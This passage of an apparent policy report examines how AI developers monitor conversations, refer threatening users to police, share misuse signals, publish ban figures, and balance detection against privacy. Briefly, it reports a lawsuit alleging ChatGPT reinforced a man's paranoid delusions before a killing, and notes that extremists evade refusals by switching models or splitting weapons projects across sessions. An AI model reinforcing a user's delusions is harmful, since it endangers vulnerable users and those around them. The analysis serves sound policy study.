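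In the seventh case, a man in his 40s in South Korea, annoyed by Claude's answers, threatened on 24 November to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. The company told the FBI, which told the Korean police. Officers visited him on 2 December, with a special operations unit on standby, and found nothing dangerous. He said he had been swearing at the chatbot as a joke. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* adds that the authorities were still considering whether he had committed a crime.

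Six of the seven cases concern threats to Anthropic. Any company would probably report a threat to kill its staff, even a doubtful one, and some of these reports seem meant more to create a record than to stop an attack. Anthropic took from Friday to Tuesday to tell the San Francisco police about a man who claimed to have a rifle and a target, a delay that is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Threats to Anthropic may also be overrepresented because reporters obtained records from the police force nearest its offices. So we can learn little from these cases about how readily the company would report a user who threatened a mosque in another country, or one who belonged to a terrorist group.

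Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. This is broader than OpenAI's threshold because it covers property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. But the policy only permits disclosure, and Brinsa objects that Anthropic has not published who decides, how quickly, or at what point a worrying conversation is reported to the police.

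### What the police receive

Developers also differ in what they hand over. In all five San Francisco chat cases, Anthropic gave the police identifying details such as names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses. But in the August case, according to The American Prospect, it cited an internal policy and would not show them the messages. In the Korean case it sent the messages too. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI supplied only his client's questions, without ChatGPT's replies.

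Withholding the messages from the police protects some of the user's privacy, but the user most needs protection from being misunderstood, and the police can't correct a misunderstanding without reading the messages. A line about killing someone reads very differently after ten pages of a short story. The chatbot's replies matter too, because the user may be answering one of its questions. A useful referral would include the surrounding exchange, the reviewers' reasons for concern, any doubts they had, and how sure the developer is of the user's identity. Several people may share an account, and someone who has stolen a password could type a threat to send the police to the account's owner.

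### What the law permits and requires

In the United States, the main rule is in the Stored Communications Act of 1986 (18 U.S.C. § 2702), which generally bars companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing their contents. One exception allows disclosure to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Another allows disclosures needed to protect the company's own rights or property, which might apply to some threats against Anthropic. Neither exception requires a company to disclose anything.

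Congress wrote the Act for services that carry messages between people. A chatbot's developer is arguably a party to the conversation, so it is uncertain how far the Act covers chats. If it doesn't cover them, the developer has more freedom to disclose them but still no duty to do so. The Act's emergency exception refers only to American federal, state or local government bodies. That may be one reason both OpenAI and Anthropic went through the FBI when the users were in Brazil and South Korea.

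Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities of the country concerned when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The crime may have already happened or only be likely, and it need not be imminent. If this duty covers ChatGPT, OpenAI's published threshold for telling the police is too high for its European users.

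It is unclear whether ChatGPT counts as a hosting service under the Act, which defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT keeps past conversations so people can return to them, which looks like hosting. But its main purpose is to generate new text, and the legislators were thinking of social networks, marketplaces and file storage. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, so it evidently accepts that the Act applies to some of what it does, but that doesn't settle whether Article 18 covers private chats.

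The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online also requires hosting services to promptly inform the authorities when they become aware of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life. The regulation applies to services that make users' content available to the public, so it fits a video site far better than a private chatbot conversation. It might cover a chat that a user has shared through a public link.

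Canada's federal privacy law for businesses lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. This was already the law in June 2025, so it did not prevent OpenAI from telling the police. After the shooting, ministers warned that they would regulate if OpenAI did not change its practices, and asked for the direct point of contact that O'Leary promised. OpenAI's February commitments are still voluntary, and a later management could withdraw them. A statute could require referrals, but it would have to define the threshold, which is hard to do, as OpenAI's three versions in eight months show.

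| Rule | What triggers it | May or must | Does it cover private chats with a chatbot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act, section 2702 | Emergency with danger of death or serious injury | May | Uncertain |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Must | Uncertain |
| EU terrorist content regulation | Terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life | Must | Probably not |
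| Canadian federal privacy law | Emergency threatening life, health or security | May | Probably |

A legal duty can change behaviour a great deal. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 under the American duty to report child sexual abuse material. Comparing this with 200 referrals a quarter is partly unfair, because software can match known illegal images but can't identify intentions that way. But the duty also means that staff only have to decide whether the material is illegal, not whether to report it.

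### The therapist's duty to warn

People who want developers to have a duty to report dangerous users often compare them with therapists. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the student killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

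California later limited this duty to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states' rules vary, and some allow therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

The comparison supports a duty in one way, by showing that the law can override even a very strong promise of confidentiality. But California's rule is narrower than OpenAI's current practice, because it applies only when there is an identifiable victim. A therapist has also met the patient, usually knows their history and can ask further questions, while a reviewer at OpenAI has text from a stranger and can't ask what it meant. A therapist's duty covers a few dozen patients, whereas OpenAI's would cover hundreds of millions of users.

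The Tarasoff case is also a warning about relying on referrals. The police did receive one, and spoke to the right man.

### Where to set the threshold

One argument for a low threshold is that a missed attack may kill several people, while a mistaken police visit is usually only unpleasant. The police can also check what a developer can't, such as whether the person owns guns or has threatened someone before. Combined with that information, a message that looks ambiguous to OpenAI might give the police enough evidence to act.

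Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer regards an attack as 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken police visit, and that referring a would-be attacker prevents the attack half the time. Referring people is then worthwhile if more than about one in 500 of them would otherwise attack. If a referral prevents the attack only one time in 20, the break-even point rises to about one in 50. The right threshold therefore depends on how well the police respond as well as on how well the developer judges its users. People who agree about every fact may still disagree about the threshold, because how many mistaken visits equal one attack is a value judgment.

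Some mistaken visits do serious harm. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI told a Canadian newspaper after the shooting that officers who turn up unannounced can distress a young person. A visit can be deadly when the police expect a gunman. In 2017 officers in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch, who was unarmed, after a hoax caller claimed that a killer was holding hostages at his address. People can also lose their jobs after an arrest, and someone with an insecure immigration status might lose the right to stay in the country.

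The police can also receive more referrals than they can handle. Suppose a developer has 10,000 worrying accounts, 800 of which belong to people planning violence, and the police can properly investigate 2,000. If the developer refers every account and the police choose at random, they will reach about 160 of the planners. If the developer sets a higher threshold and refers only the 2,000 most worrying accounts, and these include half of the planners, the police will reach 400. The higher threshold loses this advantage if the police can rank the cases better than the developer can, which they may well be able to do when they have other records on the same people. But the Southport inquiry's criticism suggests that a warning can be passed on without anyone acting on it.

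Finally, people may stop confiding in chatbots if they expect to be reported to the police. Someone who describes a violent fantasy to ChatGPT may be looking for a reason not to act on it, and the model can suggest a helpline or a doctor. If that person says nothing, the developer loses both the warning and the chance to help. The best evidence comes from therapy. Griffin Edwards, an economist, compared American states before and after they required therapists to warn about potentially violent patients, and estimated in 2014 that the laws had increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have hidden their intentions, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate may be wrong, since states differ in many other ways, and talking to a chatbot is not treatment, but the study gives some reason to doubt that more reporting always reduces violence.

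OpenAI was probably right to stop requiring a stated target, means and timing. Few attackers will state all three, and those who do are the easiest to recognise. Lowering the threshold further, to anger or an interest in past attacks, would mean reporting a vast number of harmless people and very few additional attackers. A stated wish to kill together with a practical step, such as getting a weapon, is much stronger evidence than either alone. The Florida messages allegedly contained both, whereas the Korean user only made a threat.

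A developer also has options between banning a user and telling the police. Since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes their teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). It is working on similar alerts for paused accounts. A parent may know whether there is a gun in the house and can act without criminal consequences for the child. But whether an alert helps depends on the parent. Some parents share their child's extremist views, and the victims in Tumbler Ridge included the attacker's mother.

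### Lawsuits and the prosecutors' letters

The courts may decide some of this before any legislature does. The family of a girl who was seriously injured in Tumbler Ridge has sued OpenAI for negligence, alleging that the company did not disclose what it knew. Edelson PC has brought two earlier cases over other deaths. One alleges that OpenAI's monitoring repeatedly flagged the messages of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, without any meaningful intervention. The other, which is mainly about what the chatbot told the user, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the paranoid delusions of a man in Connecticut before he killed his mother and himself.

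That is difficult to turn into a successful negligence claim. In Canada and the United States, people generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the attacker, as a therapist has with a patient. The family could argue that OpenAI took on such a role when it monitored the account, had staff assess the danger and then closed the account. OpenAI could reply that this would punish companies for monitoring their users. If the family won, other developers might protect themselves by referring almost every doubtful case, or by reviewing fewer conversations so that they knew of fewer threats.

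Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, an American group, wants AI companies to make more referrals. On 3 December 2026 it sent letters signed by 21 prosecutors to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others, accusing many AI platforms of continually failing to end conversations with clear warning signs or to alert the police to significant risks. The group's five proposed safeguards include human review of high-risk conversations about firearms and the referral of serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. Crisis teams would suit some of the cases that OpenAI chose not to refer in 2025, when users seemed likely to harm only themselves. The letters aren't binding, and the prosecutors have asked for meetings with the companies to discuss them.

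## Sharing findings and publishing figures

If OpenAI bans Robin, the invented user who asked for help with an attack, Robin can open a Claude account the same evening. Anthropic would see a new customer with no history. Boko Haram's trained users have responded to refusals by trying a different model, so a developer that improves only its own safeguards may send them to a competitor. Developers could make this harder by sharing what they find, but so far they seem to share less about misuse by violent extremists than about some other kinds of misuse.

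### What one company can tell another

File fingerprints are the easiest thing to share, because a company can share a propaganda video's fingerprint without sharing the video or anything about the uploader. But they would flag Robin's new account only if Robin uploaded a known file, such as one of the banned group's posters.

Account indicators, such as an email address, phone number or payment card, are much better for recognising Robin. Companies can scramble them before comparing lists, though this protects phone numbers poorly, since a computer can scramble every possible number and look for the match. American law generally lets one company give another a customer's account details, but not the contents of their communications. The main danger is that a mistake spreads. If OpenAI wrongly bans a researcher and every other developer copies the ban, the researcher loses access to all the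 leading chatbots. A shared indicator should prompt a review, not an automatic ban.

A company can also describe a method without naming anyone, such as how users divided a weapons project among many short sessions. Other developers can then test their own models and adjust their classifiers. This might help Claude refuse what Robin tries next, even if Anthropic doesn't learn who Robin is. Detailed descriptions would help people who want to copy the method, so companies have to share them privately and publish only the outline.

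### GIFCT and Tech Against Terrorism

GIFCT, the industry body with the shared fingerprint database, had 39 members at the end of 2025, five of which offered AI services, according to its *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). The database held about 2.4 million fingerprints of roughly 408,000 distinct items. These included about 329,000 images and 79,000 videos but only about 200 texts, which limits the database's usefulness for a chatbot.

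Each member checks a matched file and applies its own rules, so no action is automatic. GIFCT also alerts members after attacks. It did so 14 times in 2025, including after the attacks in New Orleans, Pirkkala and Delhi. Such an alert could prompt an AI developer to search for the attacker's accounts at once.

GIFCT's published lists give a partial picture of which AI developers take part.

| Developer | Part in GIFCT | Listed as using the database or preparing to |
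|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Joined in 2025, took part in that year's working groups | No |
| Google | Founding member through YouTube, took part in the working groups | Yes |
| Meta | Founding member, chairs the board in 2026, took part in the working groups | Yes |
| Microsoft | Founding member, took part in the working groups | Yes |
| OpenAI | Not among the 2025 joiners or working-group participants | No |
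| SpaceXAI | Its sister company X, a founding member, left in 2025 | No |

OpenAI could still be a member, because these lists don't cover the whole membership, and Heath says that nearly all the AI labs or their parent companies have joined. GIFCT says the members on the database list focus mainly on material that users post, so Google may check YouTube videos against the database without checking files that people upload to Gemini.

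In 2025 GIFCT convened a working group on AI, with members from companies, governments and civil society. Its *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025) rates threats by likelihood and impact. It gives priority to people using AI to find out about weapons or tactics, treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as less likely but more damaging, and considers recruitment a less common use. The ratings are based on known cases and the participants' judgement. The group, in which several developers took part, also concluded that safeguards "can rarely prevent determined misuse".

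GIFCT responded with plans for a members' portal where companies could share warning signs and build common test scenarios, so that developers could compare their results. It eventually wants to trace propaganda campaigns across platforms without identifying individuals. *GIFCT’s 2025 Working Groups Deliver Multistakeholder Outputs Progressing Safety Efforts Online* (Charley G., 2026) lists the groups for 2026, which deal with shared signals, gaming and young people, and terrorist financing. None is specifically about AI. The signals group will discuss audio, web addresses and how users move between platforms, but only the last of these would help much with someone who switches chatbots.

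Tech Against Terrorism used to mentor companies, such as Discord and Mailchimp, before they joined GIFCT (GIFCT, 2020). GIFCT took over that work in 2025. Tech Against Terrorism now contributes mainly through its incident tracker and its tests of models, which give every developer evidence of its own and its competitors' failures. Publishing a similar ranking would be awkward for GIFCT because its board consists entirely of member companies (GIFCT, *Governance*).

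AI developers can cooperate when they have a strong reason to. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were exchanging information to detect competitors who copy their models. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance (2025) announced that OpenAI had joined an international alliance against scams in December 2025. Copying threatens the developers' income, and one shared indicator can expose a network of copiers or scammers. Sharing a lone attacker's details would help only if that person moved to another service.

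Governments hold some of the missing information. The Washington Examiner reports that Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed an AI threat fusion centre to combine it with what companies and researchers know. Heath would instead add a threat-sharing system to GIFCT that covers jailbreaks and other signs of misuse as well as files. Heath's system would be easier to start because GIFCT already has members and legal agreements, but a government centre could probably handle classified reports more easily.

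### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition gave 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition gave 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Users can appeal bans, and Anthropic also publishes the number of appeals and reversals. The last two columns below are calculated from its rounded figures.

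| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The bottom row doesn't show how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. One in ten appeals succeeded, but the share of mistakes is probably lower among all bans, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of those banned. Someone with a year of saved work has more reason to appeal than a spammer with 500 disposable accounts. Dividing reversals by all bans gives one in 270, which is too low because many people banned by mistake won't bother to appeal, and the calculation counts their bans as correct.

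The true number of mistaken bans depends on how many wrongly banned users appeal. If half of them do and all their appeals succeed, 42,000 reversals would mean 84,000 mistaken bans, or 0.7 per cent of the total. If only a tenth appeal, there would be 420,000, or 3.7 per cent. Both estimates assume that Anthropic decides every appeal correctly, but it may have let some people back as a second chance and rejected others who had done nothing wrong.

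Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold, but reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people. It may also have become more generous in deciding appeals, or banned more people for reasons that are easy to disprove, such as appearing to be in a country where Claude isn't available. To find the error rate, Anthropic would have to take a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and have them reviewed by people who don't know the original decision.

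The totals also cover every kind of breach. The 2026 editions count people who broke the usage policy, the consumer or commercial terms, or the rules on supported countries. The 2025 edition mentioned only the usage policy, so the first figure may not be strictly comparable with the others. A single operation can account for thousands of bans. Because Anthropic rounds the latest total to the nearest 100,000, the number of violent extremists it banned could have risen from 1,000 to 10,000 without changing the published total.

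### Why child abuse is easier to count

Anthropic publishes much more specific figures on child abuse. In the first half of 2026, it made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. Another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or other dangers to children. Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254. *System Trust and Reporting* has no comparable count for violent extremism. Anthropic publishes separate figures under the EU's Digital Services Act, but those cover only some features of Claude.ai.

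The law accounts for much of the difference. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, an American company that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the clearing house, though it doesn't have to search for the material. The largest companies can be fined up to $850,000 the first time they deliberately fail to report. All reports go to the clearing house, so they are easy to count. No American law imposes a similar general duty to report extremist material, and much terrorist propaganda is legal to possess in the United States.

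Child abuse images are also easier to identify than extremist material. An image is usually illegal whatever the user intends to do with it, whereas a moderator may have good reasons to keep a recruitment video. Specialists have built large collections of confirmed abuse material for companies to match against. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* says the British charity added 317,101 images and videos to its fingerprint list that year. GIFCT's members added about 123,500 fingerprints to its database in 2025, and by the end of the year only about 2 per cent of all the fingerprints there had feedback from another member.

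Extremist conversations are more like the 193 reports of grooming and other dangers than the file matches, because in both cases someone has to judge what a person means to do. Those reports make up just over 1 per cent of Anthropic's total. A count of extremist cases would probably be small too, and would depend more on judgement than the headline figure for child abuse does.

Anthropic has a separate rule against violent extremism, so it could still report how many accounts it banned under that rule, even if some decisions were debatable. GIFCT asks members for regular transparency reports, but it accepts general takedown figures and doesn't require a separate count for extremism.

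### The report OpenAI has promised

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026, including the quarter when the company made more than 200 referrals to the police. OpenAI promises to explain how it trains its systems to detect and respond to violence, with anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". As Rijo points out, it hasn't committed to publishing any particular figure, and it will decide for itself which findings are "meaningful".

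A reader trying to judge OpenAI's handling of violent extremists would need at least:

- the number of accounts banned for violent extremism, with propaganda and attack planning counted separately
- how many automated flags staff reviewed, and how many turned out to be justified
- how many cases began with a user's report, another company or the police
- appeals and reversals for these bans alone
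- referrals by country, with the outcome where the police disclose it
- the usual and longest delays between a first flag and a referral
- how many people went on to commit attacks after OpenAI had missed their accounts, or had reviewed them and not told the police
- the number of active users, so that readers can turn the counts into rates

The number of missed attackers would be the most useful figure, and it is the one OpenAI has the most reason to leave out. It would include the Tumbler Ridge attacker, and the company is now defending a lawsuit over that case. The count would also be incomplete, since OpenAI would learn only of attackers whose names or devices led back to an account. But without it, a report can describe hundreds of successful referrals and still omit the most important failures.

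Publishing some of these figures carries risks. A count of one referral in a small country could identify the person, so OpenAI might combine countries or delay publication. It shouldn't publish the score at which a classifier flags a message. It should also keep its definitions the same from one report to the next. Anthropic counted pieces of child abuse content in 2025 and reports in 2026, which makes the apparent rise from 5,005 to 15,079 hard to interpret.

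### Terrorism as a category of its own

Developers publish much more about the catastrophic dangers covered by their safety frameworks than about extremist misuse. Heath wants terrorism and violent extremism to become a separate risk in these frameworks, with regular tests, shared intelligence and named officials responsible for it in government bodies. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) similarly argues that American labs and officials worry about engineered plagues and neglect the more likely ways AI could help terrorists.

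A separate category would make someone at each company responsible for checking how well a model handles questions about raids, guns and crude bombs. These questions now fall under the ordinary usage policy, which rarely leads to published tests. American legislation wouldn't necessarily change this. According to Heath, the proposed Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act would require annual assessments from the intelligence services but place no duties on developers.

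These frameworks are hard to apply to terrorism because they are built around capabilities, and terrorism is a motive. A developer can test whether a model gives expert help with a biological weapon and delay release if it does. There is no equally clear point at which a model becomes too helpful with travel, budgeting or small-unit tactics, since older models can already help with all three. A category limited to terrorism would also leave out attackers with no ideology, who may ask the same questions.

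A better approach would make attack planning a standard subject for testing and public reporting, whatever the attacker's motive, and separately record which real cases involved violent extremists. Developers could then reserve release thresholds for the few kinds of help that might make an attack far deadlier.

### What the incident-reporting laws cover

Laws that require developers to report serious incidents might seem to solve part of this problem. Most extremist misuse falls outside the American ones.

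California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The kind relevant to misuse by an attacker is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over a billion dollars of damage, in one of a few specified ways. These include expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but not help with guns or ordinary explosives, regardless of the death toll. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline.

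The EU's AI Act is broader. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, including any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health. One death is enough, whatever the weapon. But someone still has to show that the model contributed. Helping an attacker write a manifesto, as a chatbot did in Pirkkala, probably wouldn't count as leading to the injuries even indirectly, but correcting a fault in a bomb probably would. A developer could also argue that answering a user's question isn't a malfunction.

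| Law | Deadline for reporting | Shooting or ordinary bombing planned with a chatbot | Plot that the police stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger | No | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No | No |
| EU, AI Act | 10 days for a death, under the code of practice | Possibly, if the model contributed to death or serious injury | Probably not |

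None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account when it banned the user in June 2025, because nobody had yet come to harm. They also don't require developers to count the extremists they ban. The reports they require go to officials, and the public may see only summaries. California's emergency office must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027, but these wouldn't have to include a shooting planned with a chatbot's help.

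## Limiting the monitoring: privacy, speech and fairness

A developer has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few users who are planning violence. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, allows the company to monitor "any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms" to prevent misuse.

Much of what people tell chatbots is intimate. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. It found that 47 per cent said they discussed their health with it, 35 per cent their finances and 13 per cent legal questions. In the same survey, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. The search company DuckDuckGo, which markets itself on privacy, reported in Spread Privacy's *Survey* (2026) that about a third of AI users had told a chatbot something they kept from close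 friends, parents or doctors, and that only a quarter knew the police can subpoena chats.

Chatbots also encourage people to say more than they would type into a search engine. Participants in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) described how chatbots' follow-up questions drew out personal details. A system that looks for violent extremists therefore also processes confessions of old crimes, doubts about religion and complaints about the government.

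### The reaction in August 2025

On 26 August 2025 OpenAI described its reviews and police referrals partway through a long post about users in mental distress.

Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected the responses. The novelist John Darnielle mocked the idea that the police would help someone in a crisis. Charles McGuinness, an AI developer, recalled Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about technology companies and American surveillance, and said it was not paranoid to suspect that OpenAI was already passing chats to the government. Stephen Hardwick, a public defender, pointed out that criminal defence lawyers often write about crimes and so could not safely use a tool that might report them.

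Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the free-speech group FIRE, replied that the policy was a predictable response to people blaming OpenAI for what unwell users did and filing lawsuits to demand guardrails. That is partly fair, but a chatbot can refuse a request or calm a user down without staff reading the conversation, so asking for safer answers isn't the same as asking for reports to the police. A collection of angry posts doesn't show how many users objected, or whether any changed what they typed.

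Three weeks later Altman (2025), in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, called for conversations with AI to have the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer. He also listed exceptions. Automated systems would still monitor for serious misuse, and people might review threats to life, plans to harm others and dangers to society as a whole.

Altman's proposal would leave OpenAI's own monitoring in place and mainly keep chats away from courts and opponents in lawsuits. This was a pressing matter for the company because a court had ordered it to keep even the chats that users deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), that duty ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still holds some chats from April to September of that year. The second part of Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot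 With Everything. Should You?* (June 2026) recounts that in December a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand 20 million conversations to the other side.

Peter Swire, a law professor, told Quartz in *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* that conversations with doctors and lawyers are protected because people must be able to speak honestly to them. He could imagine extending that protection to a chatbot that clearly announces it is acting as a doctor or lawyer, but not to every chat. Even full legal privilege would allow some referrals, because in the United States it doesn't cover a client who asks a lawyer for help with a future crime.

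### What to scan

A developer could limit its monitoring by scanning every conversation for only a few grave dangers. A person who praised a terrorist group would then attract no attention. The developer would lose some early signs of sympathy, but these are poor evidence of violence. Scanning for a few dangers is a better compromise than checking a random 1 per cent of conversations, which would leave the rest unscanned but miss about 99 per cent of the requests for help with an attack.

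Meta has gone much further with one product, a WhatsApp mode launched on 13 May 2026 that processes users' chats with Meta's AI inside hardware the company can't see into. As Christakis points out, a company that can't read a conversation can't easily refer it to the police, hand it to a court or lose it to hackers, but it also can't step in to prevent harm.

Some safeguards could work even there. The model can still refuse, and a classifier could in principle run inside the same sealed hardware and block a reply. If Robin, the invented user, asked such a system for help with an attack, it might give none, but nobody at the company would learn of the request. A developer is in a similar position when its business customers don't allow it to keep any data, except that here the user may be anyone with a phone.

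### How long to keep it

OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* give the companies' current retention periods for consumer data. All three allow the company to keep some data longer for legal or security reasons.

| Record | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
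| ChatGPT, temporary chat | Up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT, banned content or account | No fixed limit |
| Claude, deleted chat | Up to 30 days |
| Claude, chat flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Claude, classifier scores for a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
| Gemini, saved chat | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Gemini, temporary chat | 72 hours |
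| Gemini, chat that a person has reviewed | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes it |

Deleting chats quickly protects users from outsiders as well as from the developer's own staff. Stored conversations attract hackers, and lawyers can demand them in a divorce. Christakis also warns of "reverse-prompt" warrants, which would let police ask a company to identify everyone who had typed a certain request. Such a warrant could include every student who had asked about a particular bombing, but only if the company still had the records.

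Deleting chats weakens detection most when the warning signs are spread out over time. Robin translated a slogan some weeks before asking about an attack. If Robin had used a temporary chat for the slogan, Google would normally have deleted it after three days and OpenAI after 30 days at most, and neither could have read the two messages together. In the Tumbler Ridge case, eight months passed between the ban and the shooting.

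Anthropic keeps flagged chats much longer than deleted ones, which makes sense because it concentrates storage on the accounts most likely to matter. But an automated flag is enough to start the two-year period, and most flags for violence are probably false, so the company could end up storing the sensitive conversations of many harmless people for that long. It could delete a chat soon after a reviewer dismisses the flag, though it would then have less evidence if a second flag followed. The seven-year scores are harder to defend, because a score may still count against the user after the chat is gone and nobody can check whether it was right.

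### Who may read it, and under what name

OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors read consumers' chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve its models. Users can opt out only of having their chats used to improve models. Google also uses human reviewers to protect the public, even when a user has turned off chat history or chosen a temporary chat.

A developer could let people read a chat only after two independent systems had flagged it. This would keep reviewers from reading the chats of many novelists and researchers, but they would also miss any attacker flagged by only one system. Alternatively, the developer could show the reviewer the flagged passage first and require a supervisor's approval before opening the rest. This works well for obvious jokes but badly for fiction, because the reviewer may need twenty pages to recognise a novel.

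Reviewers rarely need to know a user's name to judge whether a message is a threat. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors. But if the link disappears completely, nobody can compare the chat with the user's other chats or ban the right account. Replacing the name with a code number would solve most of this problem. The reviewer would see all of one user's relevant chats under the same code, and a separate team would look up the name only for a ban or a referral. Hiding the name would also stop a reviewer from reading a message differently because the user is called Mohammed.

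No such system hides everyone's identity, because people identify themselves in what they type. Tran and colleagues note that ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, was withdrawn after social security numbers and other personal details were found in it.

### Who checks the readers, and what the user learns

OpenAI monitors and logs all access to users' content. That should discourage an employee from looking up a former partner, but the company is checking its own staff. Christakis finds that the criteria for referring users to the police, the number of referrals and the error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. OpenAI has since published a quarterly total of referrals, but no error rate.

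An outside auditor could check a random sample of the occasions when staff opened a chat to see whether each had a valid reason. The log entry and the flag would usually be enough to tell, so the auditor would seldom have to read the conversation. Such audits are the easiest limit on monitoring to justify because they would hardly weaken detection, though they would cost the developer some money and cause it some embarrassment.

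Telling users that someone has read their chats is more difficult. OpenAI tells banned users that they broke its rules, and they can appeal. If a reviewer dismisses a flag, the user has no ban to appeal and may never know that a stranger read the chat. Immediate notice would warn a real attacker and help people work out what triggers a flag. Delaying the notice would avoid much of this. American wiretap law requires the authorities to notify the people named in a wiretap order, normally within 90 days of its end, although a judge can postpone the notice. A developer could do something similar for dismissed flags, with an exception for open investigations. The notice would alarm some harmless users, but they could at least complain.

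### Finding patterns without reading chats

Anthropic built a system called Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as its language and a one-line summary of its topic, and leaves out private details.
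2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. Another check removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.
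6. The system arranges the clusters under broader headings, which analysts can browse like a map.

An analyst using Clio might see that many people ask for help with traffic planning, but not who they are or what they wrote. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94 per cent in the right category. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final clusters. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

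This design is much better at finding trends than at finding one dangerous person. If 300 accounts use the same wording to produce recruitment posters, their summaries will resemble one another and form a cluster, even if no single request looks suspicious. Clio exposed a network of spam accounts in this way. Robin's request for help with an attack has no similar requests to form a cluster with, so the system might discard it as too rare or put it in a large group of questions about terrorism in the news. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

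Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for safety work, which drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and its results can be traced to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that this is still the case and adds that only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. The strong privacy claims therefore apply to the research version. The safety version is a fairly restrained form of account monitoring, since in 2024 the company took no automatic action based on clusters alone.

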